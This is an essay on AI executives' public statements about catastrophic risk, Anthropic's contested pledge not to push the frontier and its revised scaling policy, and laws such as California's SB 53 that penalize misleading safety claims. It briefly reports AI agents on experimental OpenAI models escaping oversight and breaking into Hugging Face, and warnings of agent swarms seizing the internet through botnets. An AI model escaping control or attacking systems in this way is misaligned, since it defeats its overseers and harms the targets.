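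Several people say they heard something similar. The pseudonymous writer Gwern recalled that a long conversation with Amodei in late October 2022 left him believing that Anthropic would build models at or past the frontier for research but release only second-best ones, waiting for somebody else to move first. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, formed much the same belief after talking to Amodei. Ruben Bloom of the LessWrong team says that Anthropic employees told him in 2022 that "Anthropic commits to not push the frontier," and offered this as a reason to worry less.

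The company's published words were weaker. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says the company generally did not publish research on making models more capable because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress." It also says the company kept the first version of its model Claude for safety research in 2022 and began deploying it once the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed. Neither the wish nor the account of past conduct is a pledge about future releases. In a comment under a forum copy of the essay, *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, a reader relayed an employee's looser version, that the company wanted to stay near the front of the pack but not at the front, so as not to speed up the race.

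In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and said it beat its peers on most of the common tests. People who remembered the promise looked for a public statement of it and found none.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, gave the fullest defense. He said that he had talked regularly with senior staff before joining and never got the impression that the company wouldn't advance the state of the art. Employees had talked about being careful over when to release models, he said, but as general thoughts about strategy. He attributed the rumor to an honest miscommunication that was distorted as people repeated it. Other employees reportedly described holding back as a de facto priority at the time, but never an explicit policy.

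Distortion in retelling could explain the belief of people who heard about the promise third-hand. It explains Gwern's and Moskovitz's belief less well, since both had spoken to Amodei himself, though they may have mistaken a description of his current plans for a firmer commitment. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary from April 2026, concedes that Anthropic may never strictly have promised anything. But he complains that the company must have known how many people believed it had and were making "major life decisions" on that basis, yet did nothing to correct them.

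A public record of informal remarks can protect a speaker as well as embarrass him. Nobody seems to have a recording of these conversations, so we can't check whether Amodei hedged. If he had said the same things on a podcast, both he and the people accusing him of breaking a promise could quote him exactly.

### The promise that employees said would count

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, pressed Anthropic employees about the frontier because he thought they had broken a promise. By his account, they replied in almost every such conversation that, whatever vague things people might have said about capabilities, the RSP was an explicit commitment and he should hold the company to it. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy "binds them to a mast."

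This is one man's report of private conversations, but a public exchange from 2023 supports it. When a critic complained that the RSP did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic evidently hadn't read it, and he quoted the passage with the commitment to pause. He also thought there was a substantial chance that the commitments would force a pause one day. Habryka set up a prediction market on that forecast, and by April 2026 traders put the probability near zero.

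If Habryka is right about those conversations, the speakers did what people ask of them by separating loose talk from a binding statement and telling the listener which to rely on. Version 3.0 of the RSP then withdrew the binding statement. Bloom, who had first heard the frontier promise and later heard the RSP offered in its place, wrote that the RSP "too has caved."

Few critics wanted Anthropic to keep the old pledge whatever the consequences. Habryka called the original policy unworkable and thought dropping it was right, but he still wanted the company to face some penalty for breaking its word. Mowshowitz took a similar position. He thanked Anthropic for admitting the change in advance, but argued that it had made future promises harder to believe, both the company's own and those between companies and governments. Karnofsky, defending the new version, had counted people's anger at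 loosened commitments as a reason to avoid making commitments. Mowshowitz was unimpressed, because he thought that anger was the only thing that had ever enforced them.

Anthropic's staff answered in different ways. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, denied that the company was making a U-turn. Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, relaying a report in TIME, adds that the board approved the new policy unanimously and that it commits the company to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, said they had misjudged how favorable the political environment would be by now. Another employee argued that updating a policy and violating it are "completely different actions," since the RSP had always allowed for revision. A critic replied that most readers had understood "we won't do this," not "we won't do this unless we publicly change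 our minds first."

Drake Thomas, also of Anthropic, conceded the most. He said that none of the versions had been particularly clear about what a "commitment" was, but that the company's tone in 2023 and 2024, and many employees' statements, had implied something much more binding than Version 3.0. He thought this showed poor judgment, including his own. He maintained that Anthropic abides by its published policies and that people should criticize it loudly when it fails to.

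### Who relied on it

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI governance, believed Anthropic and its staff had used the firmer reading to dismiss critics, recruit people who cared about safety, and argue for voluntary commitments at a time when governments were more open to strict regulation. He thought it plausible, but could not confirm, that the company had also used it to attract investors.

Thomas's reply, which Mowshowitz reproduces, is useful because it comes from inside Anthropic. He thought talk of not pushing the frontier had mattered considerably more to recruitment than the RSP had, but that the RSP "definitely played some role," and he regretted his own part in it. He disagreed about regulation, arguing that the point of voluntary commitments had been to make it easier to write them into law later. He would not discuss fundraising, except to note that Anthropic's first large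 investment round came well before the RSP.

Habryka gives an example of people relying on a company's commitment in policy arguments. When people told him that America had to beat China to powerful AI, he would answer that China would steal the models. They would reply that Anthropic had committed to protecting its models from state-backed hackers, so such protection must be possible. He had thought all along that it wasn't, and he believes some of these people would have chosen a different strategy had they known.

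Karnofsky accepted that there was probably some truth in claims like these but was surprised at how few specifics he had seen about who promised what, and who made important plans because of it. His challenge is fair, since a number of people have said publicly what employees told them, but very few have said they took a job because of it. People may have private reasons for not saying so, particularly if they still work there. Thomas's concession about recruitment is the best evidence available, since he had no obvious motive to invent it.

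The timing of a company's announcement also matters to people who rely on its pledges. According to Thomas, Anthropic staff had wide access to early discussion of something like Version 3.0 by January 2025, more than a year before its release. An employee who had joined because of the old pledge could start reconsidering then, but a legislator or job applicant could not. If a company owed outsiders only prompt notice, it could still change its mind as often as the evidence required.

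### Selective quotation and labels

Critics do quote selectively. NewsBusters reported a remark about catastrophe as one about extinction, and Khanna left out Altman's exception for catastrophic risks. Hubinger makes a similar complaint about his 2023 comments, saying that he was defending the clarity of the RSP's text and never claimed that Anthropic couldn't change it. Thomas agrees that people have taken the quotation out of context, though he accepts much of the broader charge. Habryka thinks the defense is absurd, because a company that can rewrite a commitment whenever it likes has not made one. The whole exchange is still online, and letting readers judge for themselves is a reasonable remedy for a bad quotation when the original is public.

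A speaker can also protect himself by labeling what he says. *Core views on AI safety* does this well in places, as when it describes Anthropic's research plans as "short-term bets that we are prepared to alter as we learn more." None of the complaints about the frontier or the RSP concerns a change in those plans. It takes an executive almost no time to say "this is my guess" or "this is our plan unless a rival gets there first," and a critic who then accuses him of breaking a promise will look foolish to anyone who checks.

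Qualifications do get lost when remarks are repeated, as the hedges on Altman's 2015 line were, and an interviewee doesn't control the headline. But speakers often have a reason to leave the qualifications out themselves. Habryka drafted the sentence he thought Anthropic should have used in 2023, saying that the company currently intended to follow these guidelines but that this depended heavily on what other companies did. That sentence would have been accurate, but it wouldn't have reassured anyone deciding whether to work there. A speaker who chooses "commit" over "intend" because it is more persuasive accepts some risk that people will hold him to it.

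Anthropic still uses the word "commitment," and Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors." When Thomas wrote that the company was now "committed" to reporting on risks from some models it uses only internally, Habryka asked him to say "intending" instead. Thomas offered "committed to under this policy," but Mowshowitz sided with Habryka. More usefully, the employee who distinguished updating from violating listed conduct that he would count as a serious violation, including knowingly misleading readers of a risk report and retaliating against someone who reports noncompliance.

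A commenter under Mowshowitz's post no longer trusted Anthropic's statements at all, but it distressed him that people were punishing Anthropic for breaking safety promises more than they punished OpenAI, which in his view laughed at the idea of safety. If only companies that make promises can be caught breaking them, the safest course is to make none. In the invented example, staying silent doesn't protect a company, because a listener who understands the penalty gives a silent company only a one-in-eight chance of being careful. That works only if customers, recruits and reporters ask silent companies what they would do, and think less of them for not answering.

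## The view that speakers should answer for honesty, not for outcomes

Both sides of this dispute could accept a rule that penalizes executives for saying what they don't believe, but not for being wrong or changing their plans. Under this rule, an executive who gives a forecast or describes a plan must believe it at the time. If he later stops believing it, he must say so about as publicly as he made the original remark and give reasons that outsiders can examine.

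The invented executive who fell silent shows what this would change. Frankness was worth 2 units to him, a "broken pledge" cost him 10, and half of his forecasts failed. If listeners treated 60 percent of forecasts as pledges, he expected to lose 3 units and kept quiet. Suppose the same listeners adopt the honesty rule. A failed forecast now costs him nothing unless they also conclude that he never believed it. If they wrongly conclude this about an honest speaker one time in ten, his expected loss is

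½ × 0.1 × 10 = 0.5,

so he speaks.

Speakers still have a reason not to lie. If a lie is also worth 2 units and listeners catch liars three times in ten, a liar expects to lose 3 units and is better off not lying. Kartik's model includes the same kind of penalty for lying.

The rule wouldn't protect an honest executive from everyone. Morris's adviser would still lose standing by giving a warning. Senator Moreno's complaint was that Amodei's warnings caused panic, and proof that Amodei meant them would not have answered it.

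### The 1995 safe harbor for forecasts

Congress tried to write something like this rule into securities law. In the early 1990s, shareholders often sued when a company missed a forecast and its share price fell, and companies settled even weak cases because fighting them was expensive. Supporters of reform argued that executives had responded by making fewer forecasts, which deprived investors of useful information. In 1995 Congress passed the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act over President Clinton's veto, creating a safe harbor for "forward-looking statements." Economists have since studied whether companies forecast more as a result.

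The U.S. Code gives a company two main ways to defeat a shareholder's suit over a forward-looking statement, and either is enough. The company can show that it identified the statement as forward-looking and added "meaningful cautionary statements" about important factors that could make results differ. If it can't, the shareholder still loses unless he proves that the speaker actually knew the statement was false or misleading.

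The requirement to prove actual knowledge is close to the honesty rule, since it protects a foolish forecast but not a lie. The protection for cautioned statements is further from that rule. Because the two defenses are joined by "or," a company with good enough cautions can, on a literal reading, escape liability for a forecast its chief executive knew to be false. The statute also imposes no duty to update a forward-looking statement, so an executive who stops believing his forecast can leave it uncorrected.

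Spoken remarks can qualify for the safe harbor too. The speaker must say that the remark is forward-looking, that results could differ materially, and that a readily available document explains why. A chief executive could say all this on a podcast, but he would be adding legal disclaimers to protect frank remarks. Lawyers at the time still urged caution under the new law. Wiggin and Dana's *Forward-Looking Statements Are Given Safe Harbor by Congress* advised companies to consult counsel before making any forward-looking information public, because the tests and exclusions were so numerous.

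The safe harbor does not cover statements made in connection with an initial public offering, a company's first sale of shares to the public. This exclusion matters especially to AI companies. A parallel provision for suits under the Securities Act of 1933 has the same exclusion. The usual justification is that investors know least about a company that has never had to report to them. The safe harbor also covers only companies that already file regular reports with the securities regulator, and people acting for them, so it does not cover anything Altman or Amodei said while his company was private.

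A private company can fall back on the judge-made doctrine of "bespeaks caution." According to Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024), the doctrine generally protects a forecast if the company gave sufficient warnings and did not intend to deceive investors. Because it requires both, it is closer to the honesty standard than the statute is.

### California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophe

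California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, bans deception about catastrophic risk but exempts honest mistakes. Congress, by contrast, had protected some forecasts from a ban on deception that already existed.

California's SB 53 forbids a "frontier developer" to say anything "materially false or misleading" about the catastrophic risk from its own most advanced models, or about how it manages that risk (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level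 help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

SB 53's ban exempts a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances." Both conditions must hold, so an executive who sincerely believes something absurd is not protected. In this respect the law is stricter than the honesty rule. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), legislators added the exemption and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million to meet opponents' concerns. Anthropic supported the bill.

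A statement in an interview could count as a violation, because the clause isn't limited to documents. It is harder to decide whether the executive was speaking for the company, which a court would have to find because the ban applies to the developer. The court probably would if he had described the company's safeguards, but it might not if he had offered a personal guess about the future of humanity. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, and only against developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

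Readers of the forum post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* disagreed about whether the clause would have a chilling effect. One commenter thought that saying nothing in interviews and posts would be safer than relying on the exemption, particularly for people who disagreed with prevailing opinion, as some did during the COVID-19 pandemic. The user tlevin answered that companies can't avoid the subject, since SB 53 also requires them to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and summaries of their risk assessments. The commenter replied that companies can still stay silent on podcasts and in blog posts.

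The commenter was right about the incentive, but it is probably weak. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for any company that can be fined, although repeated statements could bring repeated fines. The cost of defending a case and the bad publicity would probably worry an executive more. The word "reasonable" is a better reason for concern, because early warnings often seem unreasonable to most people at first.

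California does not appear to have brought a case under the clause by early December 2026, but in November it sued OpenAI over what it called misleading assurances about safety. In July, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in an attack that lasted about two and a half days. *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, from the California Attorney General's Office, alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it tested such models under strict control and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped. The caption cites the state's unfair competition law and public nuisance statute, not SB 53.

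The state also points out that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable." The state alleges that the reassurances were deceptive, but the warnings help show what OpenAI knew. So even if prosecutors adopted the honesty rule, a lawyer could still advise a client to warn less.

SB 53 also has gaps that give prosecutors more reason to use the older laws. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the Act did not cover the OpenAI attack, an omission that Scott Wiener, who wrote the Act, called a mistake. Under the Act's reporting rules, for example, a developer's loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. General deception laws can also be used against executives personally. The Florida Attorney General's Office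 sued OpenAI under the state's deceptive practices law in June 2026 and asked the court to hold Altman personally liable.

New York has enacted a similar ban. Its RAISE Act originally prohibited only knowing falsehoods and omissions in documents produced under the Act, according to the National Law Review, so it would not have covered a podcast. The amended version, as described in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk in nearly the same words as SB 53. The governor signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

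### Three remarks put to the test

Suppose the head of an AI company says in an interview, "I'd put the chance that AI kills a large part of humanity at 15 percent." He was dishonest if he believed something else, and the best evidence of that would be a different number given privately, such as 1 percent to his board the same week. The absence of a catastrophe wouldn't show that he lied. If his estimate later falls to 5 percent, he needn't call a press conference, but he should stop letting people quote the old number as his current view and should explain what changed his mind.

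Neither law fits this remark well. The 1995 Act's definition of a forward-looking statement covers financial projections, management's plans and objectives, future economic performance, and the assumptions behind them. The odds of human extinction don't obviously belong in any of these. SB 53 covers risk from the developer's own models, but he was talking about AI in general. If he had said "our models," he might have had to show that 15 percent was a reasonable figure, although there is no accepted method for calculating such a figure.

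Suppose he also says in the same interview, "Our plan is to have outside testers examine every new model before our own staff use it, starting in June." In January the testing firm pulls out, and he learns that June is impossible. He says nothing until a reporter asks in July. He breaks the honesty rule by staying silent for the five months before the date, not by missing it. If he had never contacted a testing firm or set aside any money, that would suggest he had no real plan when he spoke.

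If the company's shares were already publicly traded, the 1995 Act would probably protect this remark as a statement of management's plans, and the Act would not require him to correct it. SB 53 would apply if the plan had never existed, because the remark describes how the company manages catastrophic risk. Its ban on making misleading statements probably doesn't cover his later silence, since he made none after January. But if the company had put the plan in the framework that SB 53 requires, it would have to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

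Finally, suppose he says, "If our tests show that a model could help an amateur build a biological weapon, and we can't block that, we will stop training larger ones until we can." A year later a model fails the test and the company keeps training larger ones. He explains, truthfully, that he meant what he said but that a rival has since caught up.

That explanation would excuse a forecast or a plan, but this was a pledge. If sincerity and a good reason were always enough, "we will stop" would mean no more than "we expect to stop." So the honesty rule must also require leaders to keep a pledge or withdraw it publicly before its condition is met, early enough for people who relied on it to react. Mowshowitz judged Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause commitment partly on timing. He thought announcing the withdrawal was more honest than quietly breaking the commitment later, and much better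 than quietly rewriting the policy just before a release.

SB 53 would penalize the company for breaking the pledge only if the pledge were part of its published framework, which it must follow. Even then, the company could change the framework before breaking the pledge and publish its reasons up to 30 days after the change.

### Proving what somebody believed

People who worry about chilling effects can object that an honest executive has no sure way to prove what he believed. Critics will judge his beliefs by his conduct, and many will reason that nobody who thought AI could cause a catastrophe would build it. A prosecutor can get better evidence by demanding internal emails, but employees who expect this may stop writing frank ones. That could do more harm than less frank podcast interviews would, since Prat's case for privacy was strongest for a company's internal debates.

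People who want more accountability have the opposite worry, that liars will escape. Both worries can be put into the earlier example. Let *d* be the chance that listeners catch a liar, and *e* the chance that they wrongly condemn an honest speaker whose forecast has failed. Frankness and lying are each worth 2 units, and half of honest forecasts fail. A penalty *P* stops the liar without silencing the honest speaker if

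2/*d* < *P* < 4/*e*.

If listeners catch one liar in ten and wrongly condemn one honest speaker in twenty, any penalty between 20 and 80 units works. If they wrongly condemn one honest speaker in four, the penalty would have to be both above 20 and below 16, so no penalty works. A heavy penalty can therefore make up for weak detection, but only if false accusations are rare enough.

SB 53 helps somewhat with evidence. It protects employees responsible for managing critical safety risks if they have reasonable cause to believe the company has broken the law and report it to the attorney general. A safety researcher who hears her chief executive describe tests that never took place can report it. The law also requires companies to keep, for five years, unredacted copies of the safety documents they publish. These measures work better for claims about safeguards than for estimates of catastrophic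 risk, because a colleague can more easily know whether a test happened than whether somebody sincerely believes the chance of catastrophe is 15 percent.

### Stock cautions and changed minds

A company could also put "all of this is uncertain and our plans may change" under every post and then claim that it had warned everyone. Congress tried to prevent this by requiring cautions to be "meaningful." In *Asher*, a court went further and held that shareholders could examine a company's internal records to see whether its cautions were adequate, unless those cautions had included the risk that materialized. Some commentators feared that companies would respond by forecasting less. About two years later, a lawyer at Paul, Weiss found that the courts had not dismantled the safe harbor as people had feared.

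The idea behind *Asher* is also useful outside court. A caution helps the listener if it specifies what would change the speaker's mind. An employee or a legislator who hears "We will hold this model back unless a rival releases something similar" knows what to watch for, while "circumstances may change" would be true of any plan.

"We changed our minds" is harder to check, since speakers may change their minds under the honesty rule. One test is whether the reversal fits a condition the speaker named beforehand. The exception in Anthropic's old RSP applied only if a rival had reached a dangerous threshold or was about to, so that Anthropic would add little further risk. Mowshowitz reads Version 3.0 as allowing Anthropic to cross such thresholds first unless other companies commit to holding back. If he is right, the old exception did not cover the new policy, and Anthropic needed a new justification.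 It gave one, but people who had relied on the old exception had little reason to expect it.

The direction of a speaker's revisions is also informative. An honest forecaster who expects to lower his estimate next year should lower it now, so outsiders shouldn't be able to predict which way he will move next. If a company's revisions were independent and equally likely to tighten or loosen its safety plans, the chance of six loosening revisions in a row would be one in 64. Real revisions aren't independent, because the same competition can push a company the same way every time. But a company that repeatedly faces the same pressure should start allowing for it in its plans. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of the AI companies, made much the same point after Version 3.0, asking people to "not always be surprised in the same direction."

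Critics can hold themselves to the same rule. In his commentary on the new policy, Mowshowitz wrote that if Anthropic ever pauses for a long time at real cost to itself, he will publicly admit he was wrong. He asked readers to remind him if he forgets.

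## Whether AI executives have spoken less freely since 2023

If executives fear that critics will use their words against them, they should have become more careful as critics gained more to quote. Critics had little material in early 2023, but by late 2026 they had nearly four years of interviews, essays and hearings. If leaders who used to warn of catastrophe have stopped, or now do so in vaguer terms, that would be evidence of this effect.

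### How to measure a change in candor

A researcher with transcripts of everything these executives have said in public could count how often they mention catastrophe and grade how specific each mention is. A probability, a date or a described scenario is much more informative than "AI carries serious risks." She could also mark whether a remark hurts the speaker's own interests, since an executive risks more by admitting that his own model escaped than by asking for rules that would mainly bind his rivals. She could then separate the remarks a speaker volunteers from his answers to questions.

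Without that last step, a simple count can get the direction of change wrong. Suppose an executive gives ten interviews in 2023. Two interviewers ask him about catastrophe, and he raises the subject himself in three of the other eight. In 2026 he gives forty interviews. Thirty interviewers ask, and he raises it himself in one of the other ten. Catastrophe now comes up in 78 percent of his interviews, up from 50 percent, so he seems to speak more freely, but the share of interviews in which he raises it when nobody asks has fallen from 38 percent to 10 percent.

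A harder problem is that the models of 2026 are far more capable than those of 2023, so an honest executive may well be more worried now. He could give twice as many warnings and still hold back more than he used to. Comparing him with employees of the same company, who have seen much of the same evidence, is a partial check.

No published study appears to track executives' warnings over time. The nearest is Pérez-Urbina's *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), an analysis of 14 texts that leading AI executives published between 2017 and 2025. He looked for excessive trust in technology as a cure for social problems and found a broad range of attitudes. He was not looking for a trend in warnings, and 14 texts over eight years would be too few to show one.

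*Unmitigated?* (2026) is the first systematic review of what the world's 1,000 largest companies publicly say about AI risks, so there is no earlier review to compare it with, and it covers companies rather than their leaders. An estimated 62 percent of the companies acknowledged no AI risks. Developers of general-purpose AI acknowledged the most risks. Executives who talk about catastrophe are therefore unusual among business leaders.

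The remaining evidence is the quotations that reporters and campaigners chose to keep. They kept the striking ones and left out interviews in which catastrophe never came up. The quotations can therefore show that a leader was still willing to say something alarming in a given month, but not how often he passed up the chance.

### The record by leader

The Future of Life Institute has the most useful collection for 2023 to 2025. It rates AI companies on safety, and one of its indicators covers how openly each company and its leaders discuss extreme risks. For 2026 there are news reports, chiefly Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) and Huamani's *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei also set out his views at length in two essays,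 *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June and *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September.

| Leader | 2023 to 2025 | 2026 | Quoted in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Jan. 2023: the bad case is "lights out for all of us." May 2025: requiring government approval would be "disastrous." 2025: the transition will feel "impressive but manageable." | July: "We may have to pace the rate of AI development." Sept.: "we need to pace the frontier." | Future of Life Institute; Axios; Berkowitz |
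| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | July 2023: AI could enable biological weapons within two to three years. Oct. 2023: 10 to 25 percent chance of catastrophe. 2025: 25 percent. | June: AI may become "a threat to humanity." Sept.: "We must slow the pace." | Future of Life Institute; Amodei; Amodei |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Oct. 2023: take AI risk as seriously as climate change. 2025: AI "could also be terribly destructive." | Sept.: the direction of Amodei's essay "is correct." | Future of Life Institute; Berkowitz |
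| Elon Musk, xAI (now SpaceXAI) | Sept. 2023: "some chance – above zero – that AI will kill us all." 2024: 10 to 20 percent chance that AI "goes bad." | Sept.: "Dario is right." | Future of Life Institute; Berkowitz |
| Satya Nadella and Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft | May 2023: Suleyman, then at Inflection AI, signs the extinction statement. | Sept.: Nadella thinks AI that is not "under human control" is "not worth pursuing." | Huamani |
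| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | 2024: deception by AI is among the "longer-term theoretical risks." | Sept.: each company should set its own safe pace. | Future of Life Institute; Huamani |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | No warning on file. | Sept.: "we don't need any new laws." | Huamani |

### Altman

The Future of Life Institute has fairly thin evidence for its judgment that Altman has tempered his warnings. It compares two phrases from his early warnings with *The Gentle Singularity*, a 2025 blog post in which he wrote that society is "resilient, creative, and adapts quickly." One of those phrases, "lights out," came from an interview that also had an optimistic half, and the blog post was a prepared essay with an optimistic theme.

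His appearances before Congress make a fairer comparison because the setting is the same. In 2023 he urged senators to adopt federal licensing and outside audits. In May 2025 he told lawmakers that requiring government approval would be disastrous for American leadership in AI. He had changed his public position on regulation, but he hadn't necessarily become less candid, since a person can think the danger is large and still think licensing would handle it badly. Even so, the testimony and the blog post together make the Institute's reading the natural one for 2025. OpenAI was blunter that autumn than its chief executive had been. In its November update, the company called the risks of superintelligent systems "potentially catastrophic" and asked whether the whole field should slow down.

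Altman's tone changed again in the last week of July 2026, just after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Semafor reported that he called the break-in "the first security incident that I have felt very viscerally" in a podcast interview. He also said that development might have to slow to give society time to "harden" around the new capabilities. On July 29 he told reporters on Capitol Hill that he had discussed the need for a slower pace with White House officials.

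Altman's admission was damaging because it concerned a failure at his own company, but he could hardly have avoided the subject. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion on its own and had already gone to law enforcement, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Altman gave no odds or date, and by saying "may have to," he left open whether OpenAI would slow down.

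By September he was committing himself to more. Within hours of Amodei's essay, he agreed that the industry should slow down and endorsed the proposal to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. He pledged that "we will do the same," as quoted in *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026). In an interview released the same day, he told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. He also wrote that AI progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be," but insisted that it would still be rapid.

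Chris Lehane made a similar shift. Angelo reported that he urged milder rhetoric in April. In September, according to Huamani, he wrote that OpenAI would support international arrangements for deciding when companies should slow down or halt, even if that meant slower progress.

In these widely quoted remarks from July and September, Altman didn't describe the disaster he wanted time to prevent. He did describe it in January 2023, but committed himself to very little then. Which remarks are franker depends on whether the listener wants to know how bad things could get or what OpenAI will do about it.

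### Amodei

The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic's leaders raise extreme risks "regularly and pro-actively," a description it gave no other company. Amodei's output grew in 2026. On January 26 he published *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, thought worth reading more for its remedies than its warnings. Amodei did warn specifically that AI might be "only 1–2 years away" from building its next generation without human help, in a passage quoted in Lockwood's *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, called the essay "entirely consistent with his previous statements and work." Mowshowitz has often criticized Anthropic, so he would probably have noticed if Amodei had softened his warnings.

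In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, Amodei proposed that qualified outsiders test the most powerful models, much as regulators require for aircraft, and that the government be able to block a model that fails. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He thought AI might soon resemble nuclear weapons material more than airplanes. He called it his duty to be transparent about such risks and rejected the popular industry view that AI needs "better marketing."

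He gave no probability of catastrophe in the June essay. He did admit in a footnote that under policies like Anthropic's RSP, requirements of little importance can take up 95 percent of the compliance work while the requirements omit some of the biggest risks, a problem he said the company had seen several times. The admission is unflattering, but it also helps his argument that 2023 and 2024 were too early for detailed legislation. In the same month, days after filing confidentially to go public, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from a slowdown, as Bloomberg reported in *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026).

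*We Must Pace the Frontier* appeared on September 12. In it Amodei called for companies to improve their models more slowly, so that work on preventing harm could keep up. Isaac (2026), in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*, ranked it among the most forceful calls for urgent action that any leading AI executive had made. Amodei set out three steps:

1. Every leading company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access like that of its own employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once, whatever its rivals did.
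2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

In July 2025, in an interview that Fortune described as emotionally charged, Amodei said he got "very angry" when people called him a doomer who wanted to slow things down. Just over a year later, he was asking for a slowdown. He was open about the change and explained it, roughly as the honesty rule would require. He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the building of better AI, at Anthropic as well as elsewhere, and the Hugging Face attack had shown him what a more capable swarm of misaligned agents might do. He still thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn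 much from them in the extra time.

He also became more specific. In 2023 and 2025 he had given odds without a date. Now he worried that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This warning is easier to check than a 25 percent chance of things going badly, because by September 2027 outsiders should have a fair idea whether AI agents can do anything of the kind.

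People disagree about whether the essay hurt Amodei's interests. David Sacks, a former Trump official who is influential in Silicon Valley, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, it would show they were after "regulatory capture," meaning rules that suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. The first of Amodei's steps partly meets that challenge because Anthropic took it alone, but the second and third would also bind his competitors. Amodei also conceded that similar, less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic, an admission from which the company had little to gain.

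### Musk and Hassabis

Musk replied to the essay an hour after it appeared, Altman an hour and a half after Musk, and Hassabis that evening. Agreeing with someone else's essay carries little risk. Only Altman also made a promise about his own company.

Berkowitz found Musk's support shocking because Musk had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. That seems to overlook the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause, which Musk signed. His warnings have been consistent for years. He called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014, and in February 2025 he put the chance of human "annihilation" at 20 percent, according to TIME's *The 'Oppenheimer Moment' That Looms Over Today's AI Leaders*. A few months earlier he had given 10 to 20 percent for the milder outcome that AI "goes bad," so if anything his estimates became more alarming. In November 2025 he said that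 in the long run AI would be in charge, "to be totally frank, not humans." The Future of Life Institute found, however, that his company xAI published nothing about extreme risks.

Hassabis has changed least. The Institute dates his comparison with climate change to 2024, but the Guardian article it cites appeared in October 2023. In 2025 he called deception by AI systems "incredibly dangerous" and said he was very worried about it. In 2026 he proposed an industry-funded body to set standards and test models, along the lines of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers. In his reply to Amodei, he cautioned that "the details need working through." By contrast, Sundar Pichai, the head of DeepMind's owner, Google, said at the Paris summit on AI in February 2025 that the biggest risk "could be missing out."

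### Leaders who rarely or never warned

Most heads of the largest technology companies never warned of catastrophe, so they cannot have stopped. Garrison Lovely, a journalist who compiled their statements, thought the press had neglected this group. Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* recounts that when an interviewer asked Apple's Tim Cook about extinction in June 2023, he called for regulation but did not answer the question. Andy Jassy of Amazon wrote to shareholders in April 2024 about the astounding benefits of AI and did not mention extinction.

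Zuckerberg's case is a little less clear. On a podcast in 2024, he said that he stayed up at night worrying about an "untrustworthy actor" with a very strong AI, and that the concern about biological weapons made sense. He has roughly kept that view. In summer 2026, he told Axios that the concentration of AI in a few hands worried him more than "any of the specific risks others are talking about." He also wrote in The Wall Street Journal that he was surprised to find the discussion "so filled with doom." When other leaders endorsed a slower pace in September, he replied that companies already had enough reason to be careful, including "significant liability" for harm.

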